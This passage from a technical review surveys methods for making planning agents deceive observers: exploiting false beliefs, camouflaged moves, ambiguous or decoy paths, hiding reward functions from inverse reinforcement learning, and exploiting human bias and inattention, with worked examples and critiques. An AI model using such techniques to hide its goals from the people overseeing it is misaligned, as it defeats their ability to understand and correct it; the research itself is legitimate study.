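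These losses are small, which Ornik and Topcu attribute to the simplicity of the example. Whatever the agent assumes, it has little choice but to go to the goal, wait until the observer catches on, mislead it and return. This explanation seems right when the agent is unsure about $p$, but less convincing when it is unsure about the reward. An agent that expects a reward of only 1 has an expected gain of $0.9\times 1-0.1\times 10=-0.1$ from one more step at the goal, so it should leave before the observer catches on. The policy for this case probably relied on shorter visits, and the layout of the grid may partly explain why the result was similar.

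An agent may also assume the wrong value of $p$ without knowing it. Ornik and Topcu tested the effect of this error by running the policy that is optimal for $p=0.1$ against observers with other values of $p$. Small errors made little difference, but the loss became clear when the true value was off by more than 0.1, meaning the observer changed its mind more than twice as readily as the agent assumed.

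### Camouflage

In the second example, the observer knows the agent's goal but not always its position. The observer's belief is the tile where it thinks the agent is. A five-by-five grid has 25 possible positions and 25 possible beliefs, so there are 625 pairs of position and belief.

The agent can make each move openly or under camouflage. An open move shows the observer where the agent is. Under camouflage, the observer sees the agent with probability 0.1 and otherwise keeps its previous belief. The nominal reward is 10 at the goal and falls with distance from it. The agent loses this reward whenever the observer's guess is within one tile of the agent's true position, and each camouflaged action subtracts 5 from its reward.

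An agent that walks openly to its goal and stays there earns nothing at any step, although it would earn 10 per step in the long run if nobody were watching. An agent that stays at the goal under camouflage, while the observer thinks it is far away, earns $10-5=5$ per step until the observer sees it. By the same arithmetic as before, the observer takes ten steps on average to see it.

The optimal agent approaches its goal under camouflage and stays hidden there until the observer sees it. It then walks away in the open, where the observer can track it. Once it is far enough away, it returns under camouflage. Ornik and Topcu report that this strategy earns much more reward than ignoring the observer.

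The agent in this example deceives the observer by first walking away in the open, which gives the observer a true belief about where the agent is. The belief becomes false only after the agent turns back unseen, and the observer cannot tell that the belief is out of date.

Camouflage changes only the observer's belief, not the agent's position, so the agent can mislead the observer without taking a detour. Ornik and Topcu compare it to a gesture and note that their framework can include any gesture an agent makes while moving.

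### Does earning from a false belief amount to deception?

Ornik and Topcu argue that their optimal policies match the common intuition of deception. The behaviour in both examples does look like deception, partly because they chose rewards that are higher when the observer's belief is false. The definition of $L$ does not require this. If the agent received more reward when the observer was right, the same equations would produce an agent that made its goal as obvious as possible.

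The reward also does not depend on who caused the false belief. Suppose the cops suspect the wrong tile at the start, and the agent goes straight to its goal. It earns 10 for each step until they realize their mistake, although it has done nothing to mislead them. Under the definition Pawlick and colleagues borrow from philosophy, the agent deceives only if it intentionally causes or maintains the false belief. It clearly does so later in the cycle, when it walks towards a decoy, but not on its first visit to the goal. The framework counts the reward from both parts in the same way.

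Ornik and Topcu themselves discuss the restriction to reward-based objectives that Zhang and Zhu criticise. Engineers often state a robot's task in temporal logic, a formal language for requirements such as "always avoid this area and eventually reach that one". One can turn the probability of completing such a task into a reward, but this reward comes from the transition probabilities. The observer's belief could change this reward only by changing how the agent moves through the world, which the framework does not allow. Ornik and Topcu think such tasks need a new definition of deception.

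### An observer that only watches

The cops in the example take no actions. The reward of −10 stands for whatever they would do to a robber they had found out. They cannot block or arrest him, so he can always leave and try again. If the observer could detain the agent, discovery would be much worse for the agent, and waiting until the observer catches on might no longer be worthwhile.

Modelling the observer as a second player would remove this limitation, but it would require assumptions about what the observer wants and can do. It would also bring back the difficulty of solving games like the one Horák and colleagues studied. Ornik and Topcu take the observer's learning as given, so only the agent has decisions to make.

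In other work, the observer has a somewhat more active role. *Optimal Deceptive and Reference Policies for Supervisory Control* (Karabag, Ornik and Topcu, 2019) considers a supervisor that prescribes a policy for an agent, which may secretly follow another. The supervisor can choose a policy that makes deception harder. The agent's problem is convex, so any solution that can't be improved by small changes is the best overall. The supervisor's problem is not convex and is much harder to solve. In *Deception in Linear-Quadratic Control* (Kim, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), the observer knows that the agent may be deceiving it and runs a statistical test for deception.

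Liu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning*, adopt the belief-induced reward but point out that maximising it is optimal only if the agent's model of the observer matches how the observer reasons, which they think unlikely. The robust version helps only if the true rule lies in the set the agent considers. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer*, use the belief-induced reward to state their problem, but add that in practice the agent cannot see the observer's belief while it acts, and that somebody usually has to design $L$ by hand.

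The observers in both of Ornik and Topcu's examples are very easy to fool. The cops find the robber at his target, penalise him for it, and a few steps later may suspect a different target because he has walked towards it. They ignore his repeated returns. Since he spends almost half his time on one tile, counting how long he stood on each tile would probably reveal his target. Ornik and Topcu acknowledge that a single trick can deceive such an observer repeatedly, but they defend it by saying that it would eventually identify the goal of any agent that took the shortest path and stayed. That makes it a reasonable observer of honest agents, but the results are little evidence of how well an agent could deceive an observer that expected deception.

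One could give the observer a memory by including it in the belief, but the number of pairs would then grow very quickly. The agent on the grid has five possible actions, so an observer that remembered the last ten would need to distinguish $5^{10}$ sequences, nearly ten million. Allowing degrees of belief also adds many pairs. If the observer assigned probabilities to the three candidate tiles in steps of one percentage point, it would have 5,151 possible beliefs instead of three, which makes almost 129,000 pairs even on a grid of 25 tiles.

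Savas and colleagues avoid this growth by modeling an observer who assigns each possible goal a probability that depends only on where the agent started and where it is now. The agent can therefore compute these probabilities for every position before it sets out, and does not need to track the observer's belief separately. The limitation is that the observer is assumed to draw the same conclusion from a given position however the agent got there, so a long detour past a decoy looks the same as a direct route to the same place.

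## Deception as hiding or falsifying an agent's goal

The designer of a belief-induced reward must choose which beliefs the agent is rewarded for producing in its observer. In much of the later work, the aim is to keep the observer from learning the agent's reward function. Liu and colleagues give the examples of a military commander who has to conceal the purpose of troop movements and a crime writer who must not give away the ending.

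A reward function is worth protecting because anyone who knows it can predict behaviour they have not yet seen. *Preserving the Privacy of Reward Functions in MDPs through Deception* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024) gives the example of forest rangers who patrol to monitor animals. Poachers who watch the patrols can work out where the animals are. The rangers can't hide their patrols, and patrolling at random would neglect the places that matter, so they need to patrol in a way that serves their reward function without revealing it.

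Another approach is to add random noise while the agent learns, following differential privacy, a standard way of protecting individual records in a database. Chirra and colleagues object that this only makes the exact reward function hard to reconstruct. Poachers, for example, do not need exact rewards if they can tell which places rank highest. Adding noise also does not guarantee how much reward the agent will still earn.

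### Hiding the truth and showing something false

Liu and colleagues take the terms dissimulation (hiding the truth) and simulation (showing something false) from the military strategists J. Bowyer Bell and Barton Whaley.

Each has its own measure. If the observer assigns probability $P(g_i)$ to goal $g_i$, the usual measure of dissimulation is the entropy

$$-\sum_i P(g_i)\log_2 P(g_i),$$

which is highest when all goals seem equally likely. For simulation, Liu and colleagues take the probability of the likeliest false goal minus that of the true goal, and average this over the agent's steps. The result is positive when a false goal is in the lead.

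The same agent can score high on one measure and low on the other. An observer's entropy is near zero whether it is sure of the wrong goal or the right one. An agent that hides its goal perfectly gives the observer the highest possible entropy but has a simulation score of zero.

### A detour with three possible goals

Suppose a drone flies along a street grid, one block per step, and an observer knows its destination is one of three places: a hospital, a school or a warehouse. The hospital is four blocks west and four north of the start, the school is eight blocks north, and the warehouse is four east and four north, so all three are eight blocks away. The drone is going to the warehouse, but the observer initially gives each destination a probability of one third.

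The observer expects the drone to waste few steps. For each destination, the observer adds the blocks already flown to the blocks still needed and subtracts the original eight to get $w$. It multiplies that destination's initial probability by $e^{-w}$, then rescales the three probabilities to sum to one.

If the drone first flies one block east, it wastes no steps if it is going to the warehouse, but two (one out and one back) if it is going to the hospital or the school. So the probability that it is going to the warehouse rises to $1/(1+2e^{-2})$, about 0.79. If the drone flies north instead, it gets closer to all three destinations, so the observer learns nothing about its goal for four blocks.

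The drone can also start by flying one block west. The observer then assigns a probability of 0.79 to the hospital being the goal, and this probability stays the same while the drone flies four blocks north. The false belief fades only when the drone turns east. This route takes ten steps instead of eight.

| Route so far | Hospital | School | Warehouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 east | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.79 |
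| 4 north | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 1 west, 4 north | 0.79 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 1 west, 4 north, 1 east | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 1 west, 4 north, 2 east | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.79 |

The second and fourth rows describe the same street corner. When the drone reaches it from the west, it has wasted two steps whatever its destination, so the wasted steps are not evidence for one destination over another.

### The ambiguity model

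The drone loses nothing by flying north, and doing so hides its goal for half the journey. Liu and colleagues' ambiguity model is a general method for finding such actions. It starts from a set of candidate reward functions, one of which is true, and assumes that the observer knows the set but not which function is true.

The agent first obtains a separate Q-function $Q_i$ for each candidate $r_i$, as though that candidate were the true one. It then adds up how far its actions so far have fallen short of the best available for $r_i$:

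$$\Delta_i=\sum_{(s,a)}\Big(Q_i(s,a)-\max_{a'}Q_i(s,a')\Big).$$

This sum is zero if every action was optimal for $r_i$, and negative otherwise. In the drone example, without discounting, it is minus the number of wasted steps. An observer would give $r_i$ a probability proportional to $e^{\Delta_i}P(r_i)$, where $P(r_i)$ is its initial probability.

The agent discards actions that would move it away from the true reward, then picks the remaining action that would leave the observer's probabilities with the highest entropy. At the start, the drone can fly north or east without moving away from the warehouse. Flying north would leave an entropy of 1.58 bits and flying east would leave 0.96, so it flies north. After four blocks, only flying east brings it closer to the warehouse, so it has to reveal its goal.

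When there are many candidate goals, an agent that tries to keep them all plausible may zigzag between them. Liu and colleagues therefore let the agent drop a candidate from the entropy calculation once an action no longer makes progress towards it. In one of their illustrations, the agent drops a false goal at each of three turns, and its path is visibly shorter than when it keeps every candidate.

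They describe the method as having no explicit observer model, but this is hard to accept because the probabilities above model what an observer would infer. Lewis and Miller (2023) give a better defence in *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning in Model-Free Domains*, where they argue that an action which makes equal progress towards two goals leaves them indistinguishable under any method of inference. This is plausible if the goals seemed equally likely to begin with. But an observer who knows that most flights go to the hospital will still think the hospital more likely after seeing a flight head north.

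Liu and colleagues also tried an "irrationality" model, in which the agent mixes good actions with actions that make little sense for any candidate goal. They compared both models with an honest agent on 40 path-planning maps and 10 Pacman maps. The observer was a program that compared the path so far with the best path to each destination and did not account for possible deception.

The honest agent had an average simulation score of −0.24. The ambiguity model scored −0.16, a difference that was only just statistically significant ($p=0.04$). The irrationality model scored −0.13 in a mild version and −0.009 in a stronger one, whose paths were sometimes more than four times as long as the honest ones. All the averages are below zero, so the program still tended to rate the true goal above every false one. An agent that only hides its goal can't be expected to score above zero, and the ambiguity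 model closed about a third of the gap between the honest agent's score and zero.

For the test on people, Liu and colleagues recruited 69 participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and warned them that the agent might try to hide its destination. Each participant saw 38 paths, cut off after 25%, 50% or 75% of the journey, and estimated how likely each destination was. Their accuracy was close to chance when they saw only the first 25%.

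The deceptive agents did better with five possible goals than with three. With three goals and 75% of the path visible, participants were slightly more accurate about the ambiguity model's goal than about the honest agent's. The difference was under 3%, and Liu and colleagues attribute it to noise. That may be right, but the result still shows no benefit from deception in this condition.

The warning also affected how participants read honest behaviour. Early in the journey, they tended to rate a false goal above the true one, presumably because they expected a trick. The program never made this mistake on average, so tests against it miss some effects of people knowing that deception is possible.

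### Learning to be ambiguous without a model

In the path-planning tests, Liu and colleagues computed the Q-functions by value iteration from known transition probabilities. This gives correct values for every state, including those an honest agent would never visit. An agent that learns by trial and error has good estimates only for the states it has visited.

Lewis and Miller found that this difference makes the ambiguity model fail. Agents trained separately on each candidate reward mostly explore the routes to their own goals, but the ambiguous path runs between those routes. In the drone example, an agent trained to reach the warehouse might learn to fly east and then north. It would have little experience of the street due north of the start, where an ambiguous drone spends half its journey. In their tests, poor estimates from such limited exploration led to actions that neither hid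 the goal nor brought the agent closer to it, and sometimes the agent never arrived.

They fix this by exploring with the deceptive policy itself. In their "deceptive exploration ambiguity model" (DEAM), the learning agents for all the candidate rewards train together. At each step, each agent proposes an action. The program discards proposals that sacrifice too much of the true reward and chooses among the rest, favouring those with high entropy. All the agents then learn from the result, whichever one proposed the action, so they gain experience in the states that the final policy will visit.

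The choice among proposed actions has to be fairly random at first because early Q-values are inaccurate. If one learning agent's values happen to be large, the other agents' proposals look like obvious mistakes, which lowers their entropy. That agent's proposals are then chosen too often, so it collects more reward and its values grow further. Lewis and Miller prevent this by choosing action $i$ with probability proportional to $e^{H_i/\tau}$, where $H_i$ is the entropy the action would leave and $\tau$ starts high and falls during training.

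The experiments used the same 40 path-planning maps as Liu and colleagues. DEAM reached the true goal at 1.1 times the cost of the best honest path, compared with 1.6 times for the separately trained version. It hid the goal about as well as the version that used value iteration. It settled on a stable path after roughly 70% of the allotted training, while the separately trained version never did. Unlike the original, DEAM works when actions are continuous, such as a choice of speed and direction.

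A second experiment tested whether hiding the goal helps the agent. A pirate watched the agent, estimated its goal with the same kind of program, and tried to get there first. On the grid maps, the pirate caught DEAM in 54.0% of runs, the value-iteration version in 57.1% and the honest agent in 64.5%. It caught the separately trained version in 79.5%, more often than the honest agent, so an agent may do worse by deceiving badly than by being honest.

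Lewis and Miller had expected a larger advantage over honesty, and they identify two ways the deceptive agents wasted effort. Some actions lowered the pirate's confidence in the true goal without changing its best guess. If a detour reduces the warehouse's probability from 0.96 to 0.79, an interceptor still flies to the warehouse, and the drone has lost time. Other actions sent the pirate toward a false goal that lay on its way to the true one. To avoid both errors, the agent would need to know where the pirate was and predict its movements as well as its beliefs.

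### Exaggeration by linear programming

Savas and colleagues plan the deceptive policy in advance, which requires a known environment. They model an observer who expects the agent to keep its costs low but not to be perfectly efficient. For each goal, the observer expects the agent to follow the policy that minimises expected cost minus $\alpha$ times the policy's entropy. This applies the principle of maximum entropy, since the observer assumes as much randomness as is consistent with reasonably purposeful behaviour.

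If $V_G(s)$ is the value of state $s$ for an agent of this kind that is heading for goal $G$, with costs measured in units of $\alpha$, the observer's probability is approximately

$$\Pr(G\mid s_1,s)\;\propto\; e^{V_G(s)-V_G(s_1)}\Pr(G),$$

where $s_1$ is the starting state. In the drone example, if the value of a street corner is minus the number of blocks left to fly, this gives the same probabilities as in the table.

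The parameter $\alpha$ determines how much the observer infers about the agent's goal from a detour. When $\alpha$ is close to zero, the observer expects only the shortest paths. When it is very large, the observer expects almost any movement, so it learns nothing from what it sees. On a small test grid, once $\alpha$ reached 20, the best deceptive policy was a shortest path to the true goal.

Savas and colleagues then assign a cost to each state $s$ that the agent passes through before it reaches a goal. If $G^\star$ is the true goal, the cost for exaggeration is

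$$f(s)=1+\Pr(G^\star\mid s_1,s)-\max_{G\neq G^\star}\Pr(G\mid s_1,s),$$

which is low when a decoy seems much likelier than the true goal. For ambiguity, the cost is the sum of the differences between the goals' probabilities, taken over all pairs of goals.

In the drone example, the route that goes north and then east has a total exaggeration cost of 10.6. Going one block west at the start reduces this to 9.2, because it replaces three street corners where the observer is undecided, at a cost of 1 each, with five where the observer suspects the hospital, at 0.32 each. Flying four blocks north before going a block west and back raises the total to 11.9. Both detours add two steps. Since no cost is negative, a detour lowers the total only if it replaces revealing positions with misleading ones, and the late detour just adds positions to the same route.

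To find the best policy, Savas and colleagues use a linear program, an optimisation problem whose objective and constraints are all linear. Its variables $x(s,a)$ are the expected numbers of times that the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. The program minimises

$$\sum_{s,a}\gamma_a^{T_{\min}(s)}f(s)\,x(s,a),$$

where $T_{\min}(s)$ is the smallest number of steps in which the agent could reach $s$ from the start. Lowering $\gamma_a$ below 1 makes distant states count for less, which encourages longer detours. One set of constraints ensures that the agent enters each state as often as it leaves it. Another ensures that it reaches its true goal with the highest possible probability.

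A second linear program then minimises the total number of steps without reducing the deception. Without this second program, the agent could loiter in states where extra steps don't affect the deception objective. The probability of action $a$ in state $s$ is $x(s,a)$ divided by the sum of $x(s,a')$ over all actions $a'$. The solution is optimal for this observer, whereas methods that improve a path by small changes can get stuck at a worse one.

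Savas and colleagues tested this in two studies on Amazon Mechanical Turk. The first had 320 participants and used one grid with two goals. Each participant saw part of one path, guessed the goal and rated their confidence. The study compared the linear program's path with a shortest path and with paths from two earlier methods: the gradual improvement method from *Deceptive robot motion* (Dragan, Holladay and Srinivasa, 2015), and a rule from *Deceptive Path-Planning* (Masters and Sardina, 2017) in which the agent visits a decoy before the true goal.

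People guessed wrong ten times as often with the linear program's path as with the shortest path, and twice as often as with gradual improvement. The linear program's path misled them until about halfway through the journey, though the simple decoy rule also did well.

The second study, with 240 participants and four goals, was meant to separate the linear program from the decoy rule, and the linear program clearly beat it. This result is less impressive because the decoy nearest to the true goal lay on the shortest path, so the decoy rule produced the same path as an agent that made no attempt to deceive. The linear program had no significant advantage over gradual improvement in participants' first guesses. It did better when participants also named a second choice, because the true goal was more often missing from both guesses.

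These studies had many more participants than Liu and colleagues' test, but each used a single map with one path per method, so they provide fairly precise results for two maps and little evidence about others. Savas and colleagues do not report warning participants about deception, so the success of exaggeration may depend partly on observers' trust.

A simulation on the streets of Manhattan, using real traffic speeds, shows that a tight deadline can prevent deception. When the agent had to arrive within 30 minutes with a probability of at least 0.8, it took a shortest path, which was not deceptive. With 40 minutes, it had time to head for the decoy first.

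### Why randomness can reveal a reward function

All of these agents hide a destination during a single journey. Chirra and colleagues point out that this does not help against an observer who watches many journeys, since every journey ends at the goal. They consider rewards spread over many states, as with the rangers, and observers who collect demonstrations and apply inverse reinforcement learning.

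A natural defence is to behave as randomly as possible. *Security in multiagent systems by policy randomization* (Paruchuri and colleagues, 2006) formulates this as finding the highest-entropy policy whose expected reward is at least $E_{\min}$. Chirra and colleagues prove that if $E_{\min}$ is above what a purely random policy earns, this policy reveals how all possible policies rank under the true reward.

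The proof rests on an unlucky coincidence. Maximising entropy subject to a minimum reward gives the same policy as maximising

$$\lambda\,\mathbb E_\pi[r]+H(\pi)$$

for some positive $\lambda$, where $H(\pi)$ is the entropy of the policy. But maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, one of the standard methods, assumes that the observed agent maximises reward plus entropy. The supposedly private agent therefore behaves just as the observer's model expects. Changing $E_{\min}$ changes only $\lambda$, which rescales the reward without altering the ranking.

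Suppose the rangers visit one of three sites each day, and the sites are worth 1, 2 and 3. With $\lambda=2$, the best policy visits them with probabilities proportional to $e^2$, $e^4$ and $e^6$, or 1.6%, 11.7% and 86.7%. With $\lambda=0.2$, the probabilities are more even, at 27%, 33% and 40%. Poachers who count visits for long enough learn the ranking either way. They can also tell that the values are equally spaced, because the probability rises by the same factor from each site to the next.

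Chirra and colleagues propose to show something false instead. They define an anti-reward $r^-$, which is high for behaviour that the optimal policy avoids, and solve

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb E_\pi[r^-]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb E_\pi[r]\ge E_{\min}.$$

One version of the anti-reward is $r^-(s,a)=-\log\pi^*(a\mid s)$, where $\pi^*$ is a nearly optimal policy. If $\pi^*$ is the ranger policy with $\lambda=2$, the three sites have anti-rewards of about 4.1, 2.1 and 0.1. With a minimum reward of 2.2, the rangers could spend 60% of their days at the best site and 40% at the worst. Poachers would then conclude that the worst site mattered more than the middle one.

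Chirra and colleagues do not discuss the ties between policies that this anti-reward can produce. In this example, the anti-reward falls linearly as the reward rises, so every policy that earns exactly 2.2 has the same expected anti-reward, including the high-entropy policy that reveals the ranking. The same tie occurs in longer problems if $\pi^*$ comes from maximising discounted reward plus entropy, because $-\log\pi^*$ then equals a negative multiple of the reward plus terms that cancel out along a path. With this version, privacy therefore depends on which of the tied policies the solver returns. Other versions, which compare how often different policies visit each state, do not generally have this problem.

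The table gives the correlation between the true reward and the reward an observer recovered when it knew exactly how often the agent took each action in each state. Lower values mean more privacy, and the ranges cover the different anti-rewards.

| Environment | High-entropy policy | Anti-reward policies |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly generated MDPs | 0.98 | 0.43 to 0.77 |
| Frozen Lake (5 × 5 grid with holes) | 0.90 | 0.17 to 0.46 |
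| Four Rooms (9 × 9 grid) | 0.77 | 0.05 to 0.18 |
| Cyber security | 0.09 | 0.22 to 0.46 |

Chirra and colleagues conclude that their method consistently outperforms randomisation, but the last row contradicts this. In that environment, an administrator switches between network configurations, and the observer learned less from the high-entropy policy than from theirs. According to the theorem, an ideal observer would still have recovered the ranking, so the observer's algorithm probably fell short of the ideal.

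The best anti-reward policies did only slightly better than a method that adds noise, with correlations (lower is better) of 0.30 against 0.31 in random MDPs and 0.03 against 0.09 in Four Rooms. Their clearer advantage is that they guarantee a minimum reward.

Chirra and colleagues also tested observers that knew about the deception. These observers grouped the places the agent visited into clusters and fitted a reward to one cluster, either a random one or the most visited. They did worse than ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. This suggests the deception may hold up against observers that expect it, but the tests covered only two simple strategies.

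### Diversionary, targeted and equivocal deception

The anti-reward method does not specify what the observer should conclude. In *Deceptive Sequential Decision-Making via Regularized Policy Optimization*, Kim, Benvenuti and colleagues (2025) distinguish three possible aims, again with an observer that uses inverse reinforcement learning. They write each aim as an optimisation over occupancy measures $x(s,a)$, the expected discounted number of times the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. Behaviour $x$ earns a total reward $R(x)$, the sum of $r(s,a)\,x(s,a)$ over all states and actions. The difference $D(x,y)$ between two behaviours is the sum of the squared gaps between their occupancy measures. The honest optimum is $x^*$, and $\beta$ is the weight on deception.

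**Diversionary deception** aims at any false conclusion. The agent earns a bonus for behaving differently from the honest optimum:

$$\max_x\; R(x)+\beta\,D(x,x^*).$$

**Targeted deception** aims at a particular false conclusion. The designer specifies the behaviour $x_{tar}$ that would suggest it, and the agent pays a penalty for departing from it:

$$\max_x\; R(x)-\beta\,D(x,x_{tar}).$$

**Equivocal deception** aims to make a real and a false goal seem equally likely. If $N_{goal}(x)$ and $N_{decoy}(x)$ are the expected discounted numbers of visits to the real and the false goal states, the agent pays a penalty when they differ:

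$$\max_x\; R(x)-\beta\,\big(N_{goal}(x)-N_{decoy}(x)\big)^2.$$

In all three problems, the agent must still visit its real goal states a minimum number of times. Kim and colleagues note that standard quadratic programming solves the targeted and equivocal problems efficiently. The diversionary problem is harder in general because it rewards distance from $x^*$ in any direction and so may have several local optima.

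The three kinds of deception were tested in simulations of a network with five machines. Each machine is in one of four conditions, from normal to breached, and can wait, defend itself or reset. In the simplest scenario, one machine is real and the rest are decoys. The observer infers a reward function from 500 recorded runs and attacks the machine that seems most important. Without deception, the observer found the real machine at least 99% of the time.

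| Aim | $\beta$ | Attacks on the real machine (of 100) | Attacks on the intended decoy | Reward kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diversionary | 0.4 | 0 | no particular decoy | 98.04% |
| Targeted | 0.02 | 0 | 100 | 99.95% |
| Equivocal | 50 | 36 | 64 | 99.99% |

The observer in these attack counts used a neural network to estimate the rewards. More weight on deception did not always mislead it more. With diversionary deception and $\beta=0.9$, the observer attacked the real machine 42 times, about twice as often as if it had picked one of the five at random. The objective pushes the agent's behaviour away from the honest optimum, but unusual behaviour may still reveal the real machine. Equivocal deception also had uneven results. At $\beta=250$, the observer chose the intended decoy 81 times and the real machine 19 times, while at $\beta=300$ it chose each 50 times.

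Kim and colleagues define a policy as diversionary if the observer's inference is wrong in any way. Taken literally, this includes an honest policy that an observer misreads through poor inference. The definition excludes such accidents only when combined with the optimisation problem behind it, so it is weaker than the philosophical definition, which requires intention.

They also prove upper bounds on the lost reward that grow in proportion to $\beta$, so a designer can choose $\beta$ in advance to keep the loss tolerable. The bounds are loose. In a scenario with two real machines, the bound for diversionary deception at $\beta=0.4$ allows a loss of about a third, but the measured loss was under 1%.

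Deception probably reduces reward so little in these simulations largely because of the decoys. Each earns only 1% of the reward a real machine earns, so changing a decoy's behaviour barely affects the system's total. A single drone has no decoys and must mislead through its own behaviour. In the three-goal example, even the one-block sidestep towards the hospital made its journey 25% longer.

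## Deception through people's biased judgement and limited attention

Most of the observers described so far reason by Bayes' rule or something close to it, but people often don't. For example, the participants whom Liu and colleagues had warned about deception saw it in honest paths. Some researchers conclude that anyone who wants to deceive people should model how they misjudge instead of assuming they are rational. *A Descriptive Model for Modelling Attacker Decision-Making in Cyber-Deception* (2025) argues that a deceiver trained by reinforcement learning may fail against real attackers if its training did not capture human biases.

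### Overweighted chances

Wu, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2019), in *Reward-Based Deception with Cognitive Bias*, consider an adversary who moves through an MDP and collects a reward in each state. Before the adversary starts, a defender sets these rewards by dividing a fixed budget of some resource, such as police patrol hours, among the states. The defender wants the adversary to collect as little as possible, and assumes that the adversary misjudges what he will get.

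The model of misjudgement comes from prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed to describe how people choose between gambles. People tend to give small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little. An outcome with true probability $p$ receives the weight

$$w(p)=\frac{p^{\gamma}}{\big(p^{\gamma}+(1-p)^{\gamma}\big)^{1/\gamma}}.$$

Here $\gamma$ controls the strength of the distortion and is not the discount factor. With $\gamma=0.6$, people treat a 1% chance as if it were about 5.8%, a 10% chance as about 19%, and a 90% chance as only 70%. The perceived value of a reward $x$ is roughly $x^{0.88}$, so doubling a reward does not quite double its perceived value. A 1% chance of 100 dollars then has a perceived value of about 3.3, compared with 1 for a guaranteed dollar. This fits the observation that people tend to prefer the gamble, although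 both are worth a dollar on average.

The perceived reward of action $a$ in state $s$ combines the two distortions:

$$r^h_a(s)=\sum_{s'} w\big(T(s,a,s')\big)\,R(s')^{0.88}.$$

The adversary chooses each action with a probability proportional to its perceived reward, rather than always taking the action with the highest. He looks only one move ahead and remembers nothing. Wu and colleagues call such adversaries opportunistic, and cite research that attributes most urban crime to them.

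In their example, action $a$ has an expected value of 2.3 and action $b$ has 2.5, but the adversary perceives them as 2.07 and 1.86. He therefore chooses $a$ with probability $2.07/(2.07+1.86)$, about 53%. These values fit a case in which $a$ pays 2 with probability 0.9 and 5 with probability 0.1, and $b$ leads to one of two equally likely states that each pay 2.5. The adversary gives the small chance of 5 almost twice its true probability, which raises the perceived value of $a$.

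If those are the payoffs, the example also depends on the formula weighting identical payoffs separately. Action $b$ yields 2.5 in either of two states, so there is no probability to misjudge. But the formula gives each state a weight of 0.416, and the weights sum to only 0.83 instead of 1. If $b$ led to a single state with a payoff of 2.5, its perceived reward would be 2.24 and the adversary would favour it. Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 revision of the theory avoids this problem by weighting identical payoffs together.

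The bias also reduces this adversary's average reward very little. He would average 2.5 if he always chose $b$, and 2.404 if he chose in proportion to the true rewards. With the bias, he averages 2.395. Choosing at random lowers his average about ten times as much as misjudging the rewards does.

### Dividing the patrol hours

Let $U(s)$ be the amount of the resource in state $s$ and $D$ the whole budget. The defender solves

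$$\min_U\;\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{H}R(s_t)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_s U(s)=D,$$

with the further condition that the adversary reaches certain sensitive states within $H$ steps with a probability of at most $\lambda$.

This is hard because the best places to patrol depend on where the adversary goes, which depends in turn on where the patrols are. Extra patrols at one corner change the reward there, and therefore how attractive the neighbouring corners look by comparison.

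Some problems with this kind of feedback are still easy to solve. A monomial is a positive constant times powers of positive variables, such as $3x^2/y$. A geometric program minimises a sum of monomials, under constraints that can keep such sums below a limit or fix the value of a single monomial. Taking logarithms makes the problem convex, so a solver can find the best answer efficiently.

The patrol problem does not qualify because some of its constraints require a sum to equal an exact value. The hours must add up to $D$, and each action's probability times the sum of all perceived rewards must equal that action's own perceived reward. Moving all the terms of such an equation to one side produces a signomial, which is a sum of monomials with some minus signs. A signomial program can have many local optima.

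Wu and colleagues solve it by successive approximation. They start with equal hours everywhere and compute how the adversary would behave. They then replace each sum that keeps the problem from being a geometric program with the monomial that best approximates it near the current solution. They solve the resulting program, approximate again around the new solution, and stop when the improvement becomes negligible.

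For example, with two street corners and 200 hours at each, the method replaces the sum $U_1+U_2$ with $400\sqrt{(U_1/200)(U_2/200)}$. At 220 and 180 hours, this approximation gives 398, close to the true total of 400. At 300 and 100 it gives only 346, so the method makes a new approximation after each move. It finds a solution that small changes cannot improve, but a better one may exist.

The simulation used 35 intersections in San Francisco and the number of crimes reported within 500 feet of each during four weeks of October 2018. A criminal starts at a random intersection and makes 20 moves, each with a probability of at least 0.95 of taking him where he intended. His reward at an intersection is the number of crimes there divided by the patrol hours. The police have 400 hours to distribute and must keep the probability that he reaches any of three sensitive intersections below 0.3.

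The method settled on an allocation after 32 rounds, in just under four minutes. The criminal's expected total reward was 117.15, and he reached a sensitive intersection with probability 0.192. Almost half of that probability is unavoidable, because he starts at one of the three sensitive intersections with probability 3/35, or 0.086. One intersection with 48 crimes received 106 of the 400 hours, which reduced its reward to 0.45. An equal division would have given it about 11 hours and left its reward at 4.2.

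Sensitive places and places with a lot of crime received the most patrols, as they probably would have under a police chief who didn't know about prospect theory. Wu and colleagues do not compare their allocation with an equal division, or with the best allocation against an unbiased criminal, so we cannot tell how much of the result comes from modelling the bias. The contribution may be very small, because nearly every move succeeds, which leaves the criminal few unlikely outcomes to overrate, and because the weighting distorts all four directions in much the same way. One could measure the benefit by planning for an unbiased criminal and then testing that plan on a biased one.

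The weights also stay fixed, however much the adversary learns. *A Descriptive Model* scores how strongly an attacker believes a deception with the formula $(B-S)-R(E-D)$, where $B$ is belief, $S$ scepticism, $E$ experience, $D$ the fidelity of the deception and $R$ the amount of reconnaissance. Reconnaissance lowers the score if the attacker's experience exceeds the deception's fidelity and raises it if the fidelity is higher, so an attacker who studies a very good deception becomes more convinced by it.

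### Attention to the wrong sensor

People also miss things because they are looking elsewhere. *Deceptive Planning Exploiting Inattention Blindness* (Karabag, Milzman and Topcu, 2025) gives the example of a player whose fake run draws an opponent's attention while a team-mate runs unnoticed in the other direction. It models such cases as a zero-sum stochastic game. The deceiver sees the state of the game, but the target relies on sensors and can use only some of them at each step. The target updates its belief by Bayes' rule, assuming that the deceiver follows its equilibrium policy, which would be best if both parties could see the state.

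The target ignores what does not affect its decisions, which economists call rational inattention. A driver, for instance, watches the car in front and does not care how fast the other cars are going. In the model, the target picks the sensors that make the following sum small:

$$\sum_s H(\mathbf 1_s\mid\text{readings})\,\Delta(s),\qquad \Delta(s)=\max_a Q^*(s,a)-\min_a Q^*(s,a).$$

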